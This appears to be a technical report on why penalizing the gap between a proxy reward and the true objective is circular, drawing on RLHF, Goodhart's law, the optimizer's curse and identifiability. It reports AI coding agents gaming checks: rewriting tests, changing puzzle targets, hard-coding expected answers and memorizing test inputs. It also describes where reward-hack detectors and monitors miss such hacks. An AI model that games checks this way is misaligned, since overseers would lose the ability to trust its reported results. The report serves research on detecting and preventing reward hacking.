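# The circularity of penalizing an alignment gap that the overseer cannot measure

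## The gap between what is scored and what is wanted

The *overseer* is the person, institution or model that scores an AI system's outputs and sets its rewards during training. The *true objective*, V, is what the overseer wants, such as accurate reports or working software. The overseer can rarely score V directly on every output, because checking each one costs too much or requires knowledge the overseer lacks. The overseer therefore trains or selects the system using an available score, the *proxy*, U. The *gap* on an output is its proxy score minus its true value, U − V. A positive gap means that the proxy overstates the output's value.

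An overseer could penalize the gap by estimating how much the proxy overrates each output and subtracting a proportional amount from the score. But estimating the gap seems to require knowledge of V, and the overseer turned to a proxy because it lacked that knowledge.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. In this report, the policy is usually a trained language model. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it.

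### Where proxies come from

The best-known source of proxies for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each output a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

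OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank alternative answers to the same prompt. The reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model's score was the only measure of a good answer.

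Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, which limits what their scores mean. The usual fitting method makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the predicted preferences. Comparisons also carry little information about how much better the preferred answer is. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the method itself. Anyone who wants to subtract V from U must first put the two on a common scale.

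RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checkers such as answer keys and test suites. For open-ended questions, they may have a language model grade answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. These checkers and rubrics are also proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that grades only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful derivation.

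### A penalty on the gap

Suppose an overseer asks a system for a report and receives three drafts. Report C reads best and gets its main finding wrong.

| Report | Proxy score U | True value V | Gap U − V | Score after subtracting half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |

An overseer who goes by the proxy takes C, worth 2, and passes over B, worth 7. A *gap penalty* is meant to prevent this. The overseer chooses by

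U − λ · (estimated gap)

where λ is a number that sets how heavy the charge is. If the estimates are correct, B wins for any λ between 1/6 and 2. Below that range the charge on C is too light to cost it first place. Above it, even B's small gap outweighs B's lead over A. When λ is exactly 1 and the estimates are correct, the expression reduces to U − (U − V), which is V itself.

The penalty is appealing because it lets the overseer keep the easy-to-measure proxy while lowering the scores of outputs that the proxy overrates and leaving an honest draft like A alone. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, either. With λ at 1, the overseer still prefers B to C as long as the estimated gap on C exceeds the estimated gap on B by more than one point, and the real difference is six. But all of this arithmetic uses the table's V column to calculate the gaps, and an overseer in practice doesn't have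 that column.

The gap penalty is a term that the overseer adds to the objective for each output. It is easily confused with the *alignment tax*, which is the performance a whole system is found to have lost after its developers train it to be safer or more obedient. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase when RLHF left their models worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates on the original training text. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's general evaluation score before safety training minus its score afterwards, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as a family of trade-offs to measure rather than an unavoidable loss. A badly set gap penalty can add to the tax. In the example, setting λ to 3 leads the overseer to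 pick A and give up a point of true value that B would have supplied.

### Gap, absolute gap and loss

The signed gap has to be distinguished from its absolute size. Suppose the proxy had given report A a 4 instead of a 6, for a gap of −2. With λ at 1, subtracting the signed gap raises A's score to its true value of 6. Subtracting the absolute gap lowers it to 2, which penalizes a draft that the proxy had already underrated. The absolute gap is useful for measuring how inaccurate a scorer is overall. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines the signed gap the same way, then averages its absolute value over the situations a policy meets to measure that policy's misalignment. The sign convention varies in the literature. Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy from the true reward, so a positive gap in their survey means that the proxy underrates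 an output.

The loss from choosing by the proxy is a third quantity, the true value of the best available output minus the true value of the one chosen. In the example, the loss is 7 − 2 = 5, whereas the gap on C is 7. The difference can be much larger. If a proxy overstated every report by ten points, every gap would be 10, but the loss would be zero because the proxy would still rank the reports correctly.

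*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies in a simulated room. One hides any dirt it stands on, and the other, the honest policy, carries dirt to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, the hiding policy averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The honest policy is still the right choice, despite its gap of about 20 points. Knowing only that the proxy runs about 20 points high would not help an overseer tell the two policies apart, because the choice depends on how the gap differs between outputs.

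Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for trained policies. They compare a policy trained as well as possible on the true reward with one trained equally well on the proxy, and work out how much true reward the second loses. In their formula, the gap on each output appears in an exponential that is divided by its average, so a constant error cancels. A large error on a few outputs counts heavily, especially when training lets the policy move far from its starting point.

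### Why selection widens the gap

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it as a means of control. This is now called *Goodhart's law*, and it is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The three reports are a small example. Choosing one at random gives an average gap of about 2.7 and an average true value of 5, while choosing the one with the highest proxy score gives a gap of 7 and a true value of 2.

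Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later stated them more formally.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy is the true value plus a random error, part of a very high score is probably due to a positive error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case in which the true value and the error are both normally distributed. When both have a mean of zero and equal variance, an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. The expected gap between score and true value doubles from 2 to 4, although the scorer has no bias. The highest-scoring output still has the highest expected true value, and an overseer who knew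 how much of the variation was noise could calculate the expected gap.

*Extremal* Goodhart is more damaging. A proxy that tracks the true objective over ordinary outputs may stop doing so among extreme ones. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but no better at lengths beyond that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change in behavior can be sharp and come with little warning.

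In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the true objective are correlated only because of a third factor. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent manipulates the proxy to serve its own goals. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. Long tails, where very large errors are not especially rare, favor the strong form.

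### How laboratories measure the gap

Testing this requires a way to measure V. Studying how the gap grows would take a great many human labels, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model's scores instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the overseer did with the three reports.

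The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the original. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Noise alone would have kept the gold score rising with the proxy, so Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

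The method works because the experimenters chose the gold model, can run it on any output, and count its score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend.

In programming, experimenters can use hidden tests to measure the gap. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, each with a specification and a visible test suite. A hidden suite combined the same features as real use would, and the gap was the difference in pass rates between the two suites. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, and one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test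 inputs. The difference in pass rates includes honest failures as well as gaming, so it is a better measure of U − V than of cheating.

Researchers now use a stronger judge when no hidden test can check the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a better model, at 20 times the price, judged the same answers. The better judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's rose to 72%. Yang and colleagues state that the better judge "is not ground truth," so they interpret only the divergence between the two curves, not the size of the gap. That is a sensible rule for detecting reward hacking, but a gap penalty needs more than a trend because it has to assign a number to each output.

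Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single strong judge with a panel of three leading models from different developers. Among the rubric criteria that a policy newly satisfied according to its training grader, they measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. With a weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even when the strong grader supplied the rewards, strong judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training, while judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model. The trained model's answers had become more complete by the rubric's criteria, but less accurate and less relevant.

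## Why estimating the gap takes the missing information

An overseer who wants to penalize the gap without knowing the true values has to estimate V and subtract a multiple of U − V̂, where V̂ is the estimate. The charge of circularity rests on three premises: the penalty cannot work without V̂; once the overseer has V̂, the penalized score is only a mixture of U and V̂; and if V̂ comes from the same information as a well-made proxy, it agrees with the proxy, so there is nothing to subtract.

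### The argument

Every estimate of the gap implies an estimate V̂ of the true value V, because V̂ equals the score U minus the estimated gap. This is true even if the overseer estimates the gap from past experience, without trying to estimate V. Suppose past experience suggests that the scorer overrates long reports by half a point. If a long report scores 8, the overseer's estimate of its true value is then 7.5.

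Rearranging the penalized score shows what the penalty does with that estimate:

U − λ(U − V̂) = (1 − λ)U + λV̂

When λ is 0, the overseer uses only the proxy U. At 1/2, the score is the average of U and V̂. At 1, the system trains on V̂ alone. Above 1, U has a negative weight, so of two outputs with the same V̂, the one with the higher proxy score ranks lower. The penalty can therefore improve the ranking only if V̂ contains information about V that U lacks.

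Now let I stand for the information behind the proxy, such as the text of a report and the examples that shaped the scorer. Suppose that U is the best estimate of V that this information allows. That means U equals the average true value of all the outputs that would look the same to the overseer, or in symbols U = E[V | I]. Then

E[U − V | I] = U − E[V | I] = 0

The expected gap is zero on every output, so the penalty is zero too. If the overseer subtracts something anyway, the estimate gets worse, because replacing U with a different figure V̂ calculated from the same information raises the expected squared error by (U − V̂)².

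In the example, reports A, B and C had proxy scores of 6, 8 and 9 and true values of 6, 7 and 2. Suppose the overseer has checked many earlier reports and found that their scores ran one point high on average. Subtracting 1 gives 5, 7 and 8, so C still ranks first. Subtracting the exact average gap of these three reports, about 2.7, leaves the order unchanged too. C should be penalized more than B because its main finding is wrong, and the overseer can't learn that from past averages. An overseer who had checked the finding would know that C was worth little and could mark it down without a penalty formula.

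### Neglected and missing information

The weakest premise is that the proxy already makes the best use of the available information, since few real proxies do. A test suite returns only a pass or a fail, although the overseer could also read the code. A reward model may give higher scores to long answers even though everyone on the team knows that padding adds nothing.

To allow for this, let I now cover everything that the overseer knows, whether or not the proxy uses it. The gap then splits into two parts:

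U − V = (U − E[V | I]) + (E[V | I] − V)

The first part is the error from *neglected information*, which the overseer has but the proxy does not use. The overseer can calculate this error and subtract it. The second part, the error from *missing information*, has an expected value of zero given I, so no further calculation on I can correct it. Reducing it requires a new observation, such as a random audit or checking the source behind C's main finding.

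Report C could illustrate either kind of error. If its summary contradicts its data table and the scorer read only the summary, the scorer neglected information that was in the report. If the report is consistent but its data are false, the information is missing, and the scorer cannot get it by rereading the report more carefully.

The line between missing and neglected information also depends on effort. The text of a flawed proof contains everything needed to find the flaw, but an overseer may lack the skill or time to do so. The flaw would be neglected information for a perfect reasoner, but for a real overseer it is missing until somebody finds it. The overseer's information should therefore include only the conclusions that the overseer has the skill and time to draw.

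### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone chooses among several options by noisy estimates of their value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over repeated attempts, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated. Decision makers often neglect this effect, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

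*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. When those values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had reported 0.22. In that case, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

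The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the error on the best option. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

This is compatible with the earlier result that the expected gap is zero, because the two results average over different things. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, was long confused by the same apparent contradiction. An unbiased estimate is right on average across outputs with the same true value (E[U | V] = V). The argument for a zero gap requires the score to be right on average across outputs that look the same to the overseer (E[V | I] = U). Gao and colleagues' example of regressional Goodhart meets the first condition but not the second.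 Its scores are unbiased, but an output that scores 8 has an expected true value of only 4. If the second condition holds for every option, it also holds for the one with the highest score, so the optimizer's curse disappears.

Smith and Winkler's remedy converts estimates of the first kind into estimates of the second. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how true values vary before anyone sees the estimates, and then describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule gives an expected true value for each option, and the analyst ranks the options by that value. When every estimate is equally noisy and every option has the same prior, the adjustment lowers the high scores without changing the ranking.

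Correcting for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the problem, made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label gives an estimate of the number of coins and how noisy that estimate is. One box has an estimate of 50 with almost no noise. The other nine have very noisy estimates, from 36 to 60, and each holds 45 coins. A chooser who looks only at the estimates takes the box marked 60. But the nine noisy estimates average about 49, and their spread is about what noise alone would produce. A chooser who also uses the noise figures can infer that the nine boxes hold similar amounts, probably a little under 50, and take the reliable box without opening any of them.

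Ben-Haim raises an obvious difficulty with the remedy, which requires probability density functions: "where do you get these pdf's?" The box labels supplied one of them. To learn how the scorer errs, an overseer of an AI system would need outputs whose true value somebody had measured. That takes far less information than knowing V on every output, so correcting for noise is often practical. But the correction would lower C's score relative to B's only if reports resembling C had turned out badly, or unpredictably, in the past.

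### A case where a cheap check is enough

Finding the gap is not always as hard as knowing the truth. The proxy may already rule out all but one kind of error, as it does in the small programming environment that Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built in *Countdown-Code*.

The task is an arithmetic game in which a language model must combine several given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and a second contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

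The goal in the example problem is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. One trained model failed to find a solution and rewrote the test to accept any answer. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 - 10.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. They then applied reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Only two of eight models learned to hack without the example solutions. After training on the examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had previously not hacked, did so in 96% of its attempts in the final evaluation.

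They tried several remedies on this model, including a penalty p for each hack:

- a genuine solution that passes the test earns 1;
- a hack earns 1 − p;
- an attempt that fails the test earns 0.

For attempts that pass the test, this is the gap penalty with p in place of λ and the true reward in place of V̂. When p is 1, a hack gets the same reward as a failure. Khalifa and colleagues identify this limit with training directly on the true reward, which is the λ = 1 case of the identity above. They tested penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With each of these, a hack still gets more reward than an honest failure, so some incentive to cheat remains on problems that the model cannot solve.

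The penalties nevertheless brought hacking below 20%, with larger ones working better, and the true reward kept improving. Written instructions not to tamper with the test reduced hacking faster but harmed the model's legitimate work. The stricter wording drove the true reward to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%. Removing the hacks from the example solutions before training worked best, keeping hacking near zero and bringing the true reward to about 0.78. The penalty also reduced hacking on other programming problems. As Khalifa and colleagues raised it, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

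They also compare what each remedy requires the overseer to observe:

| Remedy | What the overseer must observe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the example solutions | Whether each solution is correct | Once, before training |
| Penalize hacks | Whether the model tampered with a file | On every attempt during training |
| Train on the true reward | Whether each answer is correct | On every attempt during training |

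The penalty doesn't require checking whether the answer is correct, because a wrong answer passes only if the model has edited the problem or the test. The overseer can find every such edit by comparing the returned files with the originals. This doesn't require being able to solve the puzzle, so estimating the gap is far easier here than producing a good answer.

The case still fits the circularity argument. The original test checks the task completely, so if an attempt passes and a comparison with the original files shows that the problem and the test are unchanged, the overseer knows the attempt's true value. The overseer had the original files all along, but the proxy reward did not use them. If the original test had been incomplete, a wrong answer could have passed without any tampering, and the file comparison would have found nothing.

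### How often hacks leave a signature

The signature can easily disappear, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' own follow-up tests. On HumanEval, the models they had trained to tamper with files hacked by writing the visible tests' expected answers into their code. To find these cases, the researchers gave a language model monitor the solution and both the visible and hidden tests. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

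*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested a file check. It gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. All but one of the confirmed hacks were hard-coded answers. In the other, the agent edited the test script but submitted a correct solution. Apart from that edit, the file check mostly flagged runs in which Google's agent had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. Penalizing file edits would have missed nearly all the hacks and lowered the scores of correct solutions.

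Hidden tests did better, but three of the Anthropic agent's shortcuts passed both the hidden and the visible tests. The most accurate detector was a language model that read the problem and the submitted code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 in this role raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. Besides looking for signs of cheating, this kind of judge assesses whether the code is a real attempt at the problem, which comes close to estimating V. Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large code bases.

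Larger collections suggest that tampering is the less common form of hacking. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,632 exploits by AI agents, some under more than one heading. It found 2,243 programs that passed every test with no real logic in them, and 428 that replaced or patched system software. The difference matters for detection because leading language models have much more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the code than hacks visible in its form, according to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026).

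An output can have a real gap without any misconduct, and a search for cheating will miss it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes "unearned" passes in which the test was too weak and the evidence did not show that the agent had exploited it. Even benchmarks built to detect hacking can miss gaps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known loopholes in programming tasks and reliably records whether an agent uses them, but it counts an agent that finds some other loophole as not having hacked.

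Other detectors look for statistical signs of hacking. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model, with about 14 million parameters, on records of agents' work from *Terminal Wrench*. Given one hack and one honest run at random, it ranked the hack as more suspicious about 95% of the time. That roughly matched a large language model acting as judge, at around one ten-thousandth of the cost per run. When they removed the agents' written reasoning from the records, the figure fell to 62%, and a version trained without that text reached only 76%. The detector is cheap to run because somebody had already labeled thousands of runs as hacks or honest work. Those labels are made once and used many times, much like the one-time filter in Countdown-Code.

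*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection method that doesn't need labeled hacks. The method cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the proxy reward. A model using a loophole can often earn the reward after very little reasoning. On a measure that combines missed hacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the method scored close to 1 in one mathematics test, while a monitor that read the reasoning leveled off at about 0.7. In the matching programming test, the method scored 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1.

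This method relies on two further assumptions, even though it appears to estimate the gap from the proxy alone. It assumes that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem, and that the model was not hacking before training, since its behavior at that point sets the threshold for suspicion. Both are claims about how the proxy and the true reward differ, and the proxy scores cannot confirm them. A hack that took as much reasoning as a real solution would escape detection.

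### The size of the error without its direction

An overseer can know that a score is unreliable without knowing whether it is too high or too low. Suppose a report scores 8 and its true value is equally likely to be 6 or 10. The gap is then either +2 or −2, so its average is zero, but its absolute value is 2 in both cases. If errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times their standard deviation.

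So the conditional-expectation argument rules out a penalty on the signed gap but allows one on the expected absolute gap, or on some other measure of doubt. An *uncertainty penalty* lowers a score in proportion to how unsure the scorer is. Suppose the overseer expects an absolute error of half a point on reports A and B, and three points on report C because it relies on a source that nobody has opened. Subtracting these expected errors leaves A with 5.5, B with 7.5 and C with 6, so B has the highest score.

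Here the cautious choice is better, because B is worth 7 and C only 2. But if the scores are best estimates, reports that look like C are worth 9 on average and reports that look like B are worth 8, so an overseer who always chose cautiously would lose an average of one point of true value per decision. The uncertainty penalty gives up some expected value to protect against large errors, but it does not correct the estimate of V. The penalty is sensible if a bad report does more harm than an unexpectedly good one does good, or if the overseer doubts that the errors average zero. The overseer also needs some reason to think C's score is less reliable than B's.

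### The informativeness principle

In contract theory, Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer (the principal) who hires someone (the agent) to act on the employer's behalf. The principal sees the financial outcome, x, but not the agent's effort, a. Luck also affects x, so paying by results exposes the agent to risk. Holmström asked when a further signal, y, would allow a contract that left both parties better off.

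His answer, now called the *informativeness principle*, is that y is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the agent's effort that x does not. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the factor h, which doesn't contain y, so once the principal knows x, learning y gives no more information about a. Statisticians call x a *sufficient statistic* in this case.

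*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives a simple example from insurance. A homeowner can take precautions against burglary, but these do not affect how much a burglar takes once inside, so the size of the loss adds nothing to what the burglary itself reveals about the precautions. The best policy charges the homeowner a fixed deductible and covers the rest. By contrast, if a machine's owner pays a repairman according to how long the machine runs, the owner can gain from learning which part failed. If the fault lay in a part outside the repairman's control, the best contract pays him more.

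In the overseer's problem, the proxy score corresponds to x and the estimate V̂ to y. A V̂ calculated from the proxy score alone cannot be informative, however elaborate the calculation. But Holmström also proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. A rough check of C's main finding could therefore be worth more than a precise reanalysis of its score.

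The principle does not specify how much a signal is worth. Holmström noted this, and Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb later showed that the gains from a more precise signal can fall toward zero. The comparison with AI oversight is also imperfect, because Holmström's principal can observe the outcome that matters and lacks only knowledge of the effort behind it. In his model, the problem disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the principal can charge a fixed fee and let the agent keep the whole outcome. An overseer who cannot measure V cannot do this, because there is no observed outcome to hand over.

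### Noise and regress

Circularity is a different problem from noise. Suppose the proxy U and the estimate V̂ are both unbiased measurements of true value V, with the same error variance σ². Setting λ to 1/2 averages them, and the error variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging halves the variance when the errors are independent (ρ = 0), even though V̂ is no more accurate than the proxy, but leaves it unchanged when the errors are identical (ρ = 1). An overseer can therefore tolerate a noisy V̂ as long as its errors don't repeat the proxy's. An *external anchor* is a measurement of true value whose errors are independent of the proxy's.

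The argument also does not depend on an infinite regress. V̂ is itself a proxy with its own gap, and correcting that gap would seem to require another estimate, and so on. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised this objection to the Bayesian remedy, saying that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. But if the prior and the error distribution are right, the process ends after one step, because the adjusted score is already E[V | I] and applying the same correction again changes nothing.

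New information can start the process again. An overseer who opens the source behind C's main finding has a larger I and a better estimate of V, and can stop checking when the likely benefit of another check no longer justifies the effort. The estimates don't have to be perfect, but each check has to be able to tell a good report from one that merely looks good. Some kinds of evidence fit more than one account of what the overseer wants, no matter how much the overseer collects.

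## Different objectives that fit the same evidence

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence of the available kind would determine it. An overseer who has audited too few reports can audit more, but if the alignment gap is not identifiable from the overseer's evidence, more evidence of the same kind will never show which outputs to penalize.

### Two worlds, one penalty

Suppose report C could belong to either of two worlds. In the sound world, its data are genuine and it is worth 9. In the false world, somebody invented the data and it is worth 2. The overseer sees the same texts, scores and results of past checks in both.

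| World | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Gap on C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 7 | 9 | 0 | C |
| False | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 | B |

Suppose the overseer has already corrected B's score to 7. C starts at 9, so it wins if its penalty is below 2 and loses if it is above 2. The penalty should be below 2 in the sound world and above 2 in the false world. Any rule that calculates the penalty from the evidence gives the same penalty in both worlds, so it picks the wrong report in one of them.

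Choosing at random does not solve the problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for the case where a program must infer a person's preferences from an archive. The same argument applies to the reports. The overseer's probabilities of picking B and C add up to at most 1, so the overseer picks at least one of these reports no more than half the time. In the world where that report is best, the overseer errs at least half the time. A longer archive does not help if both worlds would produce the same records with the same probabilities.

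The same ambiguity can affect a whole objective learned from ratings. If raters see everything that matters, enough comparisons determine every value up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. Such a rater judges an output by the average value of everything that might have produced it. If the rater thinks a report like C is equally likely to be sound or false, the average is 5.5, and it would also be 5.5 if false reports were worth 9 and sound ones 2.

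Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity sometimes disappears when the learning method uses a correct model of the rater's beliefs. Each kind of observation then gives an equation linking the unknown values, and there may be enough equations to solve for them. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how many comparisons the rater makes.

### Weak evidence and misleading evidence

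Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how much feedback it takes to tell two environments apart. Their rewards differ only in a "hard" share α of situations. There, a comparison label favors the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one environment and 1/2 − ε in the other. Everywhere else the label is a coin flip. Let γ be the value lost by using the policy that is best in the wrong environment. After n queries, the expected loss in whichever environment is worse for the learner is at least

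(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here κ is the most information that one label from a hard situation can give about which environment is real, and it is about 8ε² when ε is small. Labels from other situations give no information about this, and on average at most nα of the n queries concern hard situations. Halving α therefore doubles the number of queries needed to bring the bound down to a given level.

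Gaikwad then adds a *calibration oracle*, which flags hard situations without revealing the better action. The learner can now skip the easy situations, request labels only on the hard ones and follow the majority. Reducing the expected loss to η takes at most

(1/(2αε²)) · log(γ/η)

queries. This count includes the situations that the learner skips, which is why it still grows as 1/α. The number of labels does not depend on α. If ε is 0.1 and the target loss is 1% of γ, about 230 labels are enough. With 1% of situations hard, the learner has to look through about 23,000 to find them. Without the flag, a learner who took a majority of all the labels would need about 2.3 million for the same guarantee, because the coin flips would dilute the signal. A flag that catches only a share τ of the hard situations multiplies the number to look through by 1/τ.

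These savings require the labels to differ between the two environments, which Gaikwad's definitions don't ensure. Suppose C is the better choice in the first environment and B is the better choice in the second. Labels favor the better choice with probability 1/2 + ε in the first environment and 1/2 − ε in the second, so they favor C with probability 1/2 + ε in both. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both environments, and no number of them can separate the two, with or without the flag. The lower bound remains true but is far too optimistic, since the loss never shrinks.

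The oracle result applies to a milder problem, in which labels slightly favor the better choice in both environments. The overseer's evidence is weak but not misleading, and a flag shows where to collect more of it. If the labels are misleading, the flag shows only where the overseer needs another kind of check.

### Goals and mistakes

Anyone who learns the true objective from human behavior has to decide which behavior reflects what people want and which reflects their errors. If a rater prefers C to B in the false world, the rater may care about accuracy but have missed the invented data, which would make the gap on C 7. The rater could also care only about readability, and then C is the best report and deserves no penalty.

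Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behavior and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy π, and so can predict every action, but must still find a pair with p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the goals are.

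The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- the person has no goals and simply behaves this way;
- the person's only goal is to take exactly the actions they take, and they plan perfectly;
- the person's only goal is to avoid exactly those actions, and they always choose the worst option.

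Each of the absurd explanations needs only a description of π and a few extra instructions. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because one short step turns any explanation of π into a description of π. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

Reversing both the goals and the planner also leaves the behavior unchanged. A person who wants accurate reports and usually recognizes them can also be described, at almost the same length, as a person who wants inaccurate reports and usually fails to find them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include many details of human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine.

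The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want and how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree that somebody has made a mistake. The assumptions easily rule out a rater who wants inaccurate reports, but they help less in deciding how much a real rater cares about readability.

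### A proxy that is safe under every objective

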